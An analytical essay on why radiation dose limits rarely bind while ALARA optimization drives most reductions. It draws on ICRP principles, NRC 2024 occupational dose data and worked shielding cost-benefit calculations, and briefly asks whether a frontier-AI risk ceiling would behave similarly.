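# Why radiation dose limits rarely bind and optimization does the regulatory work, and whether an AI risk ceiling would be similar

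## Limits, optimization and what it means for a limit to bind

Radiation protection is the set of rules and practices that guard people against ionizing radiation, which can damage living cells by knocking electrons out of atoms. It covers people such as hospital radiographers, repair crews in nuclear power plants and those who live near the plants. In most countries it works through two requirements. A dose limit is the legal maximum dose that one person may receive in a given period, whatever it costs to stay under it. Optimization, usually called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), requires reducing doses below the limit as far as is reasonable, given cost and social factors.

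Most measured doses lie far below the limits, and specialists usually credit optimization. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), a federation of professional societies, calls it "the dominant factor controlling exposures" in its guiding principles on reasonableness. In June 2026, Michael Lewandowski, president of the Health Physics Society, an American professional body, restated the society's position that writing ALARA into US regulations has kept most workers' doses well below the limits. Both may well be right, but other explanations could also fit the low doses. Telling these explanations apart requires clarity about what a limit is for and what it would mean for one to have an effect.

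### Doses, thresholds and the straight line

The basic physical quantity is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in tissue divided by the mass of the tissue. Its unit is the gray, one joule per kilogram. A gray of one kind of radiation can do more harm than a gray of another, and some organs develop cancer more readily than others, so two weightings follow. The definitions in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* amount to this:

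- equivalent dose to an organ = the sum, over types of radiation, of radiation weight × absorbed dose
- effective dose = the sum, over organs, of tissue weight × equivalent dose

Both results are in sieverts. The tissue weights add up to 1, so a uniform dose to the whole body has the same value after weighting. A dose of 10 millisieverts (mSv) to the lungs alone counts as 1.2 mSv, because the lungs have a weight of 0.12. From here on, "dose" means effective dose. American regulations use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv or 1,000 millirem (mrem). For scale, natural background radiation gives the average person about 2.4 mSv a year.

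Radiation harms people in two ways. At high doses it kills so many cells that tissue stops working properly, as in a skin burn. Specialists call these effects deterministic, and they appear only above some threshold dose. Other effects occur at random and are called stochastic. They include cancer and, in principle, damage passed on to descendants. A higher dose makes stochastic effects more likely but not more severe, so a leukemia that follows a small dose is no milder than one that follows a large dose.

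Keeping a dose below the threshold for deterministic effects prevents them, but nobody has established a threshold for cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928 whose recommendations underlie most national rules, therefore relies on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. This model takes the added cancer risk to be proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so no dose stands out as a natural place for a limit. Publication 60, ICRP's 1990 recommendations, put the risk of fatal cancer at 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the whole population. A worker who receives 20 mSv thus incurs an added risk of 0.02 × 0.04, or 8 in 10,000. At 2 mSv the added risk is 8 in 100,000, and at 0.2 mSv it is 8 in a million.

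ICRP has been open that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is an assumption. Its 2007 recommendations, Publication 103, described LNT as the best practical approach to managing risk at doses below about 100 mSv a year. IRPA acknowledges scientific uncertainty at a few mSv a year, the range that almost all practical decisions about protection concern. Some researchers think there is a threshold, or even that small doses are beneficial, while others think LNT understates the risk. In *Essentials of the System of Radiological Protection* (2025), Rühm, Applegate and colleagues defend the model as a prudent basis for policy, extrapolated from medium and high doses, where there are data. That is a good reason to use it for policy, but it isn't evidence of the effect of a 2 mSv dose.

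### Justification, optimization and limitation

ICRP's system rests on three principles, whose current form is in Publication 103. Justification requires any decision that changes people's exposure to do more good than harm. Adding radioactive material to toys or cosmetics fails this test almost automatically. Optimization requires whoever controls a source to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account. In situations that can be planned in advance, limitation requires each person's total dose from regulated sources to stay within a fixed limit.

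Optimization applies to each radiation source separately, while the dose limit applies to a person's total dose, so each can prevent problems that the other doesn't. A contract welder who works at three power plants in a year might receive a well-optimized dose at each and still accumulate too much. Optimization can also be unfair within a single plant, because the cheapest way to cut the total dose may be to concentrate most of it on a few people. To address this second problem, ICRP uses dose constraints, which are planning values for one source or task, set below the limit. Planners rule out options that exceed the constraint before they weigh costs.

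ICRP said in 2007 that the best option under optimization is not necessarily the one with the lowest dose. In 1990 it had held that society has no interest in making the next dose reduction if the resources required are "seriously out of line" with what it would achieve, provided that individuals already have adequate protection.

Dose limits do not apply to patients. A cap on a patient's dose could prevent a useful scan or weaken a course of radiotherapy, so patient protection relies entirely on justification and optimization. ICRP also lifts the limits for informed volunteers who are saving lives in an emergency.

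The optimization principle is older than its name, and its wording has become less absolute over time. In 1954 ICRP urged every effort to reduce exposures to the "lowest possible level". Publication 1 (1959) changed this to "as low as practicable". The 1966 recommendations used "as low as readily achievable", and by 1973 the phrase had become "as low as reasonably achievable", with economic and social considerations written in. Publication 26 (1977) made optimization one of the three principles, and Publication 60 added dose constraints to it.

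Taken literally, the 1954 wording requires operators to keep reducing doses until they switch off the source. Each later version allows more consideration of cost. This softens the requirement but also makes it more practical, since "lowest possible" is more of an exhortation than an instruction, while an engineer can carry out a duty to weigh costs against doses and an inspector can check it.

### Why there is anything left to reduce

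Whether it makes sense to reduce doses below a limit depends on the shape of the risk curve. Suppose radiation were harmless below 30 mSv a year. A limit of 20 mSv would then prevent all the harm, and cutting a worker's dose from 15 mSv to 10 would cost money without improving their health. IRPA likewise states that optimization at low doses would not apply under a threshold model.

Under LNT, by contrast, each millisievert avoided brings the same benefit however low the dose already is. Reducing a worker's dose from 15 mSv to 14 removes a risk of 4 in 100,000, and so does reducing it from 2 mSv to 1. But the cost of each reduction tends to rise as the cheap measures run out. It is reasonable to stop when the next reduction would cost too much for what it gains, which might be just under the limit at one installation and at a hundredth of it at another. This is why ICRP declines to name in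 advance a dose at which optimization should stop.

The argument for optimization requires only that risk keeps falling as dose falls, not that the relationship is linear. If it is linear, the value of avoiding a millisievert does not depend on the person's other doses, so a plant can assess its own contribution without knowing a worker's whole dose history. The distinction is relevant now because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposal *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, from July 2026, describes ALARA as "predicated on LNT" and would remove it from US regulations. Doubts about the exact slope at low doses weaken the case for spending heavily to reduce them, but only a true threshold, or something close to one, would eliminate that case.

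### What the limits are and what ICRP means by them

ICRP recommends a limit of 20 mSv a year for workers, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. It recommends 1 mSv a year for members of the public. US law sets the same limit for the public (100 mrem) but allows workers 50 mSv (5 rem) every year, with no five-year average.

The American limit of 50 mSv a year comes from ICRP's 1977 recommendations, Publication 26. ICRP compared radiation work with occupations known for high safety standards, in which accidents killed on average no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 each year. Experience suggested that the average radiation worker received no more than a tenth of the limit, so a limit of 50 mSv implied an average dose of about 5 mSv. By the risk estimates of the time, that kept the average worker's risk below 1 in 10,000 a year. ICRP therefore already expected most doses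 to be far below the limit when it chose it. The NRC adopted the 1977 recommendations, with some exceptions, when it last overhauled its standards in 1991, the same year ICRP published their successor.

By then ICRP had raised its estimate of the cancer risk several times over and had lost confidence in the comparison with other industries. Publication 60 pointed out that safety standards differ between countries and change over time, and that accident statistics are averages over whole industries while a dose limit applies to one person. ICRP asked instead at what dose, received year after year, the consequences for an individual would be widely regarded as unacceptable. It acknowledged that this was a social judgment.

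It sorts exposures into three grades. An "unacceptable" exposure is one that no reasonable person would accept in normal operation. A "tolerable" one is unwelcome but bearable. An exposure is "acceptable" only once protection has been optimized. The limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable, so a worker's dose of 19 mSv is lawful, but that alone does not make it acceptable. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Homma, Le Guen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same division, in which limits concern whether a risk is tolerable and optimization concerns whether exposures are as low as is reasonable.

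The limit therefore does not separate safety from danger. ICRP's Publication 60 says that people "widely, but erroneously" treat it as a line between the two, and that legislation encouraged the mistake by making any breach of a limit an infraction. Publication 103 argues that, under LNT, no clear distinction between "safe" and "dangerous" can be derived. It discusses demarcation in connection with constraints and reference levels (planning values for emergencies and for existing contamination) rather than limits.

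In the same paragraph, Publication 60 names a second error that matters more here, the belief that a dose limit is the simplest and most effective way to keep exposures low and force improvements. Where justification and optimization worked well, ICRP expected "few cases" in which anyone would have to apply a limit. ICRP gives no dose data for this causal claim in that passage.

### When a limit binds

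A limit binds if it changes what people do, so that raising it would raise doses with everything else unchanged, including the duty to optimize. Dose records alone cannot show whether a limit binds, because they don't include the doses people would have received under a higher limit.

A dose limit can bind even when almost nobody's dose is near it, so checking for doses close to the limit is not enough to tell whether it binds. In an invented example, annual doses in a maintenance crew follow a bell curve around the planned figure, with a standard deviation of 3 mSv, because some jobs turn out worse than expected. The limit is 20 mSv, and the manager will accept no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that any given worker exceeds it. The manager can then plan for at most about 10.7 mSv, so doses will average roughly half the limit and hardly anyone will come close to it. If the limit were 50 mSv,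 the same manager could plan for about 41 mSv with the same caution, and would have a reason to move some way toward that figure if higher doses allowed a smaller crew or a shorter shutdown.

A second plant could also average 10.7 mSv if its manager stopped adding shielding because the next layer would have cost too much for the dose it saved. Raising the limit would change nothing at this plant, even though its dose records could be identical to the first plant's.

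In real planning, the limit can affect doses through the dose constraint. ICRP advises setting the constraint for a job so that workers do not exceed the limit. A planner who is optimizing may therefore be choosing among options that the limit has already narrowed, in which case both the limit and optimization contribute to the resulting low dose.

A limit can also bind for some people and not for others. If the legal maximum doubled, a dentist's assistant who receives 0.1 mSv a year would probably notice no difference, but a specialist who moves from one reactor shutdown to the next might well be offered more work. Lowering a limit far enough may make it bind even if raising it would not have increased anyone's dose, so evidence from a cut does not settle what an increase would do.

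Most specialists believe that dose limits matter less than ALARA. This raises the question of whether a risk ceiling for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) would also matter less than a duty to reduce risk further. The ceiling would be the maximum tolerable probability of a defined catastrophe from an AI system, a developer or the whole industry. The duty would require developers to lower the risk below that ceiling until more reduction would be unreasonable.

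## How far below the limits measured doses fall

Of the US workers' records that showed any dose in 2024, 96% were below a tenth of the 5 rem (50 mSv) annual limit, and none exceeded the limit. These figures come from the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, published in March 2026. The report covers every commercial power reactor and nuclear fuel plant in the United States, and some of the firms that make radioactive materials or use them to inspect metal.

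A limit would affect the most exposed people first, so average doses are a poor guide to whether it matters. In the 2024 figures, those people are few, and most do the same kind of work.

### The distribution of workers' doses in 2024

Employers and plant operators filed 133,240 records, one for each person they monitored. More than half (73,902) showed no measurable dose. The other 59,338 break down as follows:

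| Industry | Records with measurable dose | Under 0.5 rem | 0.5–1 rem | 1–2 rem | 2–5 rem | Average measurable dose (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 52,082 | 50,924 | 1,045 | 106 | 7 | 0.09 |
| Fuel plants | 3,267 | 3,177 | 83 | 7 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Industrial radiography | 2,746 | 1,789 | 513 | 342 | 102 | 0.50 |
| Isotope makers and nuclear pharmacies | 1,221 | 1,114 | 46 | 48 | 13 | 0.19 |
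| Separate spent fuel stores | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Total | 59,338 | 57,026 | 1,687 | 503 | 122 | 0.11 |

The NRC's industry table lists 119 records at 2 rem or more. It omits three people at an isotope manufacturer in Idaho, whose doses of 3 to 4 rem appear only in the NRC's list of companies. Including them brings the total to 122.

Two rem is a useful threshold because it equals ICRP's limit of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. The NRC declined to adopt that limit in 1991, citing its regulatory experience.

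Reactors account for 88% of the measurable records and 72% of the collective dose (the sum of everyone's doses), but only 7 of the 122 records at 2 rem or more. Radiography firms account for less than 5% of the measurable records but 102 of those 122. All five people with doses between 4 and 5 rem worked for radiography firms. The highest dose of the year was 4.453 rem, or 89% of the limit, and seven people exceeded three quarters of the limit.

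### Why industrial radiographers receive the highest doses

Industrial radiographers look for hidden flaws in welds, boilers and aircraft parts by passing gamma rays through the metal. The rays usually come from a sealed capsule of iridium-192 or cobalt-60, which sits in a shielded container between exposures.

A worker can reduce the dose from such a source by spending less time near it, standing farther away or putting something dense in between. Doubling the distance from a small source cuts the dose rate to about a quarter. A firm with a permanent facility can build thick walls and bring the parts to the source. But a pipeline weld can't be moved, so the crew must take the source to the weld. The NRC points out that an oil platform or a raised tank offers little shielding and may leave no room to step back.

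The 2024 doses fit this explanation. At the two firms that worked only at a fixed location, the average measurable dose was 0.04 rem and nobody reached 0.1 rem. At the 49 firms that worked at temporary sites, the average was 0.51 rem. The comparison is weak, though, because the fixed-location firms monitored only 12 people in total.

Working in the field cannot fully explain the high doses, because doses vary widely among firms that do it. Three of these firms (American Piping Inspection, Protect and High Mountain Inspection Services) had about 30% of the radiography workers with a measurable dose, but 81 of the 102 who received 2 rem or more. At High Mountain, 18 of the 66 workers with a measurable dose reached 2 rem. Mistras Group, which also works at temporary sites, had 241 workers with a measurable dose. They averaged about a quarter of a rem, and none reached 2 rem. All these firms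 have the same legal limit and the same duty to optimize. The difference may come from the type of job, the number of exposures each worker makes or how careful the firm is, but dose records don't show how much each factor contributes.

The records allow a rough check on whether the limit itself was keeping radiographers' doses down. The number of people falls steadily as dose rises, from 342 between 1 and 2 rem to 77 between 2 and 3, 20 between 3 and 4, and 5 between 4 and 5. Each group is about a quarter the size of the one before, with no cluster just below 5 rem, as there would be if many radiographers had stopped work just short of the limit. If the pattern had continued past 5 rem, one or two people would have exceeded the limit. None did, but that difference is far too small to prove anything. The lack of a cluster doesn't show that the limit had no effect either, since each firm may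 keep its own margin below 5 rem.

Isotope manufacture has a smaller group of highly exposed workers. International Isotopes Idaho monitored 39 people, who averaged 1.04 rem, and six of them received 2 rem or more. Nuclear pharmacies, which prepare radioactive drugs, averaged 0.10 rem. Fuel plant workers had low doses too, but about a third of their collective dose came from radioactive material inside the body, mostly inhaled uranium.

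Some workers may come closer to the separate US limit on dose to the skin of the hands, feet and other extremities, which is 50 rem a year. The highest such dose in 2024 was 38.1 rem, 76% of the limit, and nine people received more than half the limit.

### Reactor crews who work at several sites

The table counts some people more than once. A contractor who works at five plants in a year has five records, each showing only part of the year's dose. This makes the workforce look larger and individual doses look smaller than they are. It also hides each person's total dose, which the limit applies to.

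The NRC corrects for this by matching records to individuals. In 2024, 22,509 people had records from two or more licensees (holders of an NRC license), and together they accounted for 65,170 of the 133,240 records. Replacing those records with one per person leaves 90,579 people, of whom 42,352 had a measurable dose. The collective dose stays the same, at 6,816 person-rem, so the average measurable dose rises:

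- by record: 6,816 ÷ 59,338 = 0.11 rem
- by person: 6,816 ÷ 42,352 = 0.16 rem

Reactor operators reported 96% of the people who moved between sites, so the correction matters most for reactors. It raises the number of reactor workers at 1 rem or more from 113 to 374, and the number at 2 rem or more from 7 to 17. Even so, only about 1 in 2,100 reactor workers with a measurable dose reached 2 rem, compared with about 1 in 27 in radiography.

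Across all industries, the NRC's count of people who received 2 rem or more rises from 119 to 130. That was a fairly ordinary year, as the annual count ranged from 74 to 224 between 2014 and 2024. Seven people in total exceeded 5 rem over those years.

Most of a reactor's collective dose comes from shutdowns, when crews open the reactor vessel to replace fuel and do maintenance in radioactive areas. The Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina recorded 0.3 person-rem in 2023, when it had no shutdown, and 19.7 person-rem in 2024, when it spent 33 days refueling. Dose also depends on the reactor's design. Boiling-water reactors averaged 95 person-rem per reactor in 2024, and pressurized-water reactors averaged 32. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the reactor drives the turbines directly and carries radioactivity into them, while a pressurized-water reactor keeps the radioactivity in a loop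 separate from the turbines.

Collective dose also varies widely among plants of the same design, even though they share the same dose limit. From 2022 to 2024, the average yearly collective dose per reactor at pressurized-water sites ranged from 13 person-rem at Shearon Harris to 57 at Watts Bar in Tennessee. At boiling-water sites it ranged from 64 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to 306 at Fermi 2 in Michigan. But the average dose per worker at Fermi 2 was only 0.165 rem, because the plant spread the dose over many people.

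For other countries, the NRC uses the Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), a database set up by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that covers 31 countries and about 90% of the world's operating commercial power reactors. In 2024, pressurized-water reactors abroad averaged 50 person-rem, compared with 32 in the United States. Boiling-water reactors averaged 20 abroad and 95 in the United States.

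The second comparison is misleading. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the database kept counting them as operational, and Japan supplies about 30% of the data on boiling-water reactors. Idle plants in Japan and Germany also lower the foreign average for pressurized-water reactors, so foreign plants that are running probably average more than 50 person-rem.

These figures are a poor guide to how near anyone came to a limit, because a collective dose of 50 person-rem could mean 1,000 people at 0.05 rem each or 20 people at 2.5 rem each.

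### What the workers' records leave out

The most serious gap in the American data is in radiography, the occupation with the highest doses. Many states, known as Agreement States, license radiography firms and isotope manufacturers themselves. According to the NRC, these states oversee more than eight times as many such facilities as it does, and they don't have to require the facilities to report doses to the NRC. The 51 radiography firms in the 2024 data are therefore probably a small minority. The number of American radiographers above 2 rem is likely to be well over 102, but the records don't show whether the proportion is higher or lower at the missing firms.

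The same gap affects the correction for people who move between sites. If a radiographer works for an NRC licensee in the spring and a state-licensed firm in the fall, the NRC's total may include only the spring dose. The total also leaves out doses from work at Department of Energy sites.

Other occupations are missing altogether. Hospitals and mines are not among the categories of licensee that must report, so the data do not cover doctors who stand beside patients during X-ray-guided procedures or miners who breathe in radioactive radon gas.

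Averages also depend on who wears a dosimeter, the badge that measures dose. Employers must monitor adults likely to receive more than 10% of a limit from sources outside the body, and anyone who enters an area of high radiation. Many also give badges to visitors and office staff, which adds thousands of zero readings. Leaving out the zeros helps, but any reading above zero still counts as measurable. Some people were monitored for only a few weeks, so a low annual dose may reflect a short job. Counts of people above 1 or 2 rem are more informative because extra badges for office staff do not change them.

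No one was recorded above 5 rem, but that result depends partly on how employers interpret unusual readings. If an employer concludes that a badge was exposed but its wearer was not, for example because someone left the badge near a source, the reading does not enter the worker's official record. The NRC notes that first estimates after an incident are often deliberately high, and that it is not uncommon for later reviews to bring them back under the limit. These judgments may be entirely justified, but the published totals depend on them.

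Recorded doses can also be too low. A badge left in a locker does not measure its owner's dose, and a worker who expects to lose paid work when nearing the limit has a reason to leave it there. The published data do not show how often this happens, and the NRC does not require employers to report the measurement uncertainty in their readings.

These weaknesses matter much more for the high doses than for the low doses that make up most of the records. Seventy percent of the measurable records are below 0.1 rem, so a badge would have to miss 98% of the dose for one of those workers to have exceeded 5 rem. A radiographer with a recorded dose of 4 rem would need only a few unrecorded jobs to exceed it.

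### Doses to the public

Members of the public, whose limit is 100 mrem a year, do not wear badges, so regulators estimate their doses from what a facility releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in the early 1990s for facilities other than power reactors and described the results in *National Emissions Standards for Radionuclide Emissions* (1996).

About 6,000 licensed hospitals, laboratories and drug manufacturers were then using radioactive material in forms that could escape into the air. The agency wrote to more than 600 randomly chosen licensees. All but three replied, and 367 of those that replied used such material. The agency calculated the dose to the nearest resident with a computer program called COMPLY, using each facility's releases and data from the closest weather station. It separately examined sites where it expected higher releases, such as uranium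 mills, research reactors, waste incinerators and large university hospitals.

The highest estimated dose from any facility in either group was 8.0 mrem a year, or 8% of today's limit. The median was 0.00069 mrem, about what a person receives from natural background radiation in a minute and a half.

The EPA chose the size of the random sample to be 95% confident of finding a dose that 99% of facilities would not exceed, which required at least 300 facilities. If more than 1% of all facilities had doses above some level, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include none of them would be less than 0.99^300, or about 5%. The sample therefore supports a claim about nearly all facilities, but it could easily have missed a few with much higher releases. The separate search for likely high emitters partly guarded against that.

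The study covered only radioactive material released into the air, so it can't show that total public doses are tiny. It left out liquid discharges, radiation that comes straight from a source, and facilities that use only sealed sources, which release nothing into the air. The doses are also modeled, so any error in a facility's reported releases carries through to the result. Under EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards*, power reactors and other plants in the uranium fuel cycle have a stricter public limit of 25 mrem a year to the whole body. A dose from one of these plants that looks low against 100 mrem may therefore be closer to the limit that applies.

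When the EPA collected the study's data, the NRC's public limit was still 500 mrem, five times today's figure. The EPA had a stricter standard of 10 mrem for releases into the air, but had suspended it for these facilities while it gathered evidence. For licensees other than power reactors, ALARA was only general guidance until the NRC's revised rules took effect in January 1994.

These very low doses occurred when the limit was far above them and optimization was not yet mandatory. Facilities may have followed the guidance anyway, or prepared for the 10 mrem standard. But a hospital laboratory that handles small amounts of radioactive material may release very little whatever the rules require. In that case, neither the limit nor optimization would explain much of the gap between the doses and the limit.

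## How the optimization calculation sets a dose

Many nuclear workplaces would expose their staff heavily without shielding, ventilation or remote tools. ICRP's cost-benefit method calculates how much of this protection is enough. In simple cases, the resulting dose depends on what protection costs and how much it is worth paying to avoid a dose. The legal limit affects the result only if protection is very expensive.

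### Comparing the options

ICRP (1983) set out the method in its Publication 37. It has four steps:

1. List the available levels of protection, such as walls of different thickness.
2. Estimate what each would cost and the collective dose that would remain.
3. Convert the remaining dose into money, using a value per person-rem (the sum worth spending to avoid one person-rem).
4. Add the two amounts and choose the option with the lowest total, leaving out any that would put someone above the dose limit.

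Suppose ten people work near a radiation source for a year. Without shielding, each would receive 5 rem, for a total of 50 person-rem. Each centimeter of shielding costs $2,000 and halves the dose, and the plant scraps the shield at the end of the year. These figures are invented, but the value per person-rem, $5,200, is the NRC's.

| Shield (cm) | Cost of shield | Remaining dose (person-rem) | Remaining dose in dollars | Total | Dose per worker (rem) |
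|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50 | $260,000 | $260,000 | 5 |
| 2 | $4,000 | 12.5 | $65,000 | $69,000 | 1.25 |
| 4 | $8,000 | 3.1 | $16,250 | $24,250 | 0.31 |
| 6 | $12,000 | 0.78 | $4,060 | $16,060 | 0.08 |
| 7 | $14,000 | 0.39 | $2,030 | $16,030 | 0.04 |
| 8 | $16,000 | 0.20 | $1,020 | $17,020 | 0.02 |
| 10 | $20,000 | 0.05 | $250 | $20,250 | 0.005 |

The 7 cm shield has the lowest total. Dividing the cost of each added centimeter by the dose it saves gives the same answer. The seventh centimeter costs about $5,100 per person-rem saved, just under the $5,200 that avoiding a person-rem is worth. The eighth costs about $10,200 per person-rem saved, so it isn't worth buying.

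ICRP warns that leaving out an option can lead to the wrong choice. Someone who compared only the 4 cm and 10 cm shields would pick 10 cm, although 7 cm is better than either.

### Why the limit drops out

If the shield can have any thickness t, the quantity to minimize is:

total cost = c × t + α × S0 × exp(−μt)

Here c is the cost per centimeter, α is the value per person-rem, S0 is the collective dose with no shield, and μ is how strongly the material weakens the radiation. If μ is 0.693 per centimeter, each centimeter halves the dose.

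A thin extra layer costs c per centimeter of thickness. It saves dose worth α × μ × S per centimeter, where S is the dose still getting through. The first layers save a great deal because S is large, and each later layer saves less. The total is lowest when the saving has fallen to equal the cost, so that αμS = c. The best remaining dose is therefore:

S = c ÷ (αμ) = 2,000 ÷ (5,200 × 0.693) = 0.56 person-rem

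That is roughly 0.06 rem per worker, about 1% of the US limit. The shield that achieves it is about 6.5 cm thick.

Neither the limit nor the starting dose appears in the formula. A source ten times as strong would need another 3.3 cm of shielding, but the workers behind it would receive the same 0.06 rem. Cutting the limit from 5 rem to 2 rem would not change that dose. The workers' limit would affect this plant only if it were below 0.06 rem, which is stricter than today's limit for the public. But doubling α would halve the dose, because one more centimeter of shielding would then be worth its cost.

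The starting dose matters only if it is already below c ÷ (αμ). In that case, even the first layer of shielding costs more than it is worth, so the best choice is to add none.

ICRP gives the example of a concrete wall along a laboratory corridor. The calculation starts with a wall just thick enough to keep anyone standing against it within the annual limit of 5 rem, then works out how much more concrete is worth adding. The concrete costs $100 per cubic meter, the wall protects one worker for every 15 square meters, and exposure lasts 20 years. Even if avoiding one person-rem is valued at only $100, the best wall reduces the highest possible dose to about a tenth of the limit. ICRP assumed that the average worker receives a tenth of the highest dose, or about 0.05 rem a year. With a stricter limit, the starting wall would be thicker, but less concrete would be added and the finished wall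 would be the same.

The starting dose drops out of the formula only because each layer of shielding removes a fixed fraction of the radiation. In ICRP's simplest model of ventilation, by contrast, doubling the airflow halves the dose from airborne radioactive material and doubles the running cost. The best dose then rises with the square root of the source's strength, so a mine whose rock gives off four times as much radioactive gas should have twice the dose. Doubling α reduces the best dose by only 29%. The limit still doesn't appear in the formula, but a strong enough source can raise the best dose to the limit.

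### How costly shielding must be for the limit to bind

The limit overrides the calculation when the dose with the lowest total cost is higher than the law allows. For shielding, with the dose shared equally among N workers and a limit of L per worker, this happens when:

c ÷ (αμN) > L

In the example, the 5 rem limit would change how much shielding the plant buys only if shielding cost more than about $180,000 per centimeter, 90 times the assumed price, and the source were stronger. The assumed source gives workers exactly 5 rem without any shielding, which is within the limit. If both were true, the amount of shielding with the lowest total cost would leave workers above 5 rem, and the plant would have to buy more to meet the limit. Under a 2 rem limit, the same would happen at 36 times the assumed price.

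These multiples depend heavily on how many people the shield protects and how long it lasts. If one worker received the whole 0.56 person-rem, shielding would need to cost only nine times as much for the 5 rem limit to bind. A shield that protected ten people for 20 years would be worth making much thicker, and the best annual dose would be a twentieth as large.

The condition therefore suggests that doses will be high in small crews, on short jobs and where shielding is hard to install. Industrial radiographers at temporary sites fit this description and have the highest doses in the NRC's records. That is consistent with optimization, but it would also be true if radiography firms ignored α and just did what was practical at each site.

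### What a person-rem is worth

The NRC's figure is the product of two numbers, which the NRC explains in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022):

$9.0 million × 0.00058 = about $5,200 (in 2014 dollars)

The first number is the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such values mainly from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. The NRC averaged the values used by the EPA and the Department of Transportation. The second number is the EPA's estimate of the risk of fatal cancer per rem.

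Both numbers are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the cancer risk alone runs from about half the central estimate to nearly twice it. The NRC therefore tells its analysts to test their results with $2,600 and $7,800 as well. In the shielding example, these values give doses of 0.11 and 0.04 rem per worker.

When the NRC first needed an official value in the 1970s, published estimates ran from $10 to $980 per person-rem. It found no consensus and in 1975 adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. The regulation on the design of reactor waste systems still uses $1,000, but the NRC raised the value for most other purposes to $2,000 in 1995 and later to $5,200. At $1,000, each worker in the example would receive 0.29 rem, 6% of the limit.

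The limit is irrelevant only if society puts a fairly high price on dose. In its 1983 examples, ICRP used $100 to $200 per person-rem. The example for Publication 55, a ventilation system for a small uranium mine, also uses $200, according to Perez, Sahyun and colleagues. At $100, the shield in the example above would leave each worker with 2.9 rem, so lowering the limit to 2 rem would make it bind. The comparison is a little unfair, since shielding was also cheaper in 1983.

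For some measures, the exact dollar value placed on a unit of dose hardly matters. ICRP estimated in 1983 that rare-earth screens, which let X-ray machines produce an image with less radiation, could save up to two thirds of the dose to patients. The screens cost a few tens of dollars per person-sievert of skin dose avoided, or less than $1 per person-rem.

Values abroad are similar to the American one. The NRC reports that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board approved a value of a statistical life equivalent to $5.4 million to $8.2 million in 2014 dollars. With the American risk estimate, that is about $3,100 to $4,800 per person-rem. Academic estimates of the value of a statistical life vary far more. In a 2003 review cited by the NRC, Viscusi and Aldy found values from $200,000 to $69 million in wage studies from various countries.

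Many American operators, especially those running power reactors, assign a higher dollar value to a person-rem than the NRC does. The NRC gives no figures for these higher values, but it attributes them to labor costs and shortages of workers with unusual skills. It expects operators to keep using the higher values and considers them legitimate, because its own value of $5,200 per person-rem covers only health effects.

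This may be one way the limit influences doses. A welder who has used up most of the year's permitted dose can't do much more work in radioactive areas, and a replacement may be expensive or unavailable. Avoiding a rem then saves the plant money as well as protecting the welder's health. If this scarcity doubled a plant's value per person-rem to $10,400, the best dose in the shielding example would halve, and workers' recorded doses would be about half a percent of the limit. Raising the limit would leave the welder more permitted dose, which would reduce α and increase doses. The NRC does not say how much of the shortage comes from dose limits rather than from an ordinary lack of skilled welders, so the size of this effect is unknown.

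Delayed harm also makes the price harder to set. Radiation-induced cancers usually appear years after the exposure, and long-lived waste may expose people not yet born. Businesses normally discount future costs, treating a dollar lost in 30 years as less serious than one lost today. ICRP let national authorities decide whether to discount future harm to health, and warned that discounting could change the results substantially.

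### High individual doses and gross disproportion

The basic calculation counts only the collective dose, so it treats 100 workers at 0.1 rem and five workers at 2 rem as equally bad. Many people would disagree. ICRP therefore allows an additional term:

cost of harm = α × S + β × (a sum over groups of workers that depends on individual dose)

The factor β weights the second part. ICRP leaves the exact form to the decision maker, but the extra cost per rem would normally rise with a person's dose. In a made-up example, each worker's first rem in a year costs $5,200 and any further dose costs $15,600 per rem. The doses to the 100 workers at 0.1 rem would then cost $52,000 in total, and the doses to the five workers at 2 rem would cost $104,000.

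ICRP's reasons for the second term include people's greater aversion to larger risks, "the anxiety due to the existence of dose limits", and managers' concern about the consequences of exceeding a limit. The limit can therefore affect the calculation even when doses are well below it. But where everyone's dose is very low, as in the shielding example, ICRP considers the second term negligible.

ICRP notes that rotating workers to keep individual doses down usually increases the collective dose, and that having many people each work briefly on one task is inefficient.

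British law gives extra weight to safety in a different way. Employers must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution that costs slightly more than its benefit is worth is therefore still compulsory.

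Gross disproportion works as a multiplier on α. If k is the ratio of cost to benefit at which an employer may stop, the best dose becomes c ÷ (kαμ). The law sets no single value for k. With k = 3, the plant in the example would add 1.6 cm of shielding, and the dose would fall to about 0.02 rem per worker. The extra shielding would cost about $3,200 and avoid harm valued at $1,900.

k and α appear in the formula only as a product, so a low value of life with a high multiplier can have the same effect as a high value with no multiplier. A country's value per person-rem is therefore a poor guide to how strict the country is. At k = 3, the British range of $3,100 to $4,800 would be equivalent to $9,300 to $14,400, well above the American figure.

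### If low doses were less harmful

The best dose also depends on the LNT model. Suppose there is no threshold, as the model assumes, but the model overstates the risk at low doses tenfold. The value per person-rem would fall to $520, and the best dose would rise to 0.56 rem per worker. That is still only 11% of the limit, so the error in the slope would have to be very large for the limit to bind here.

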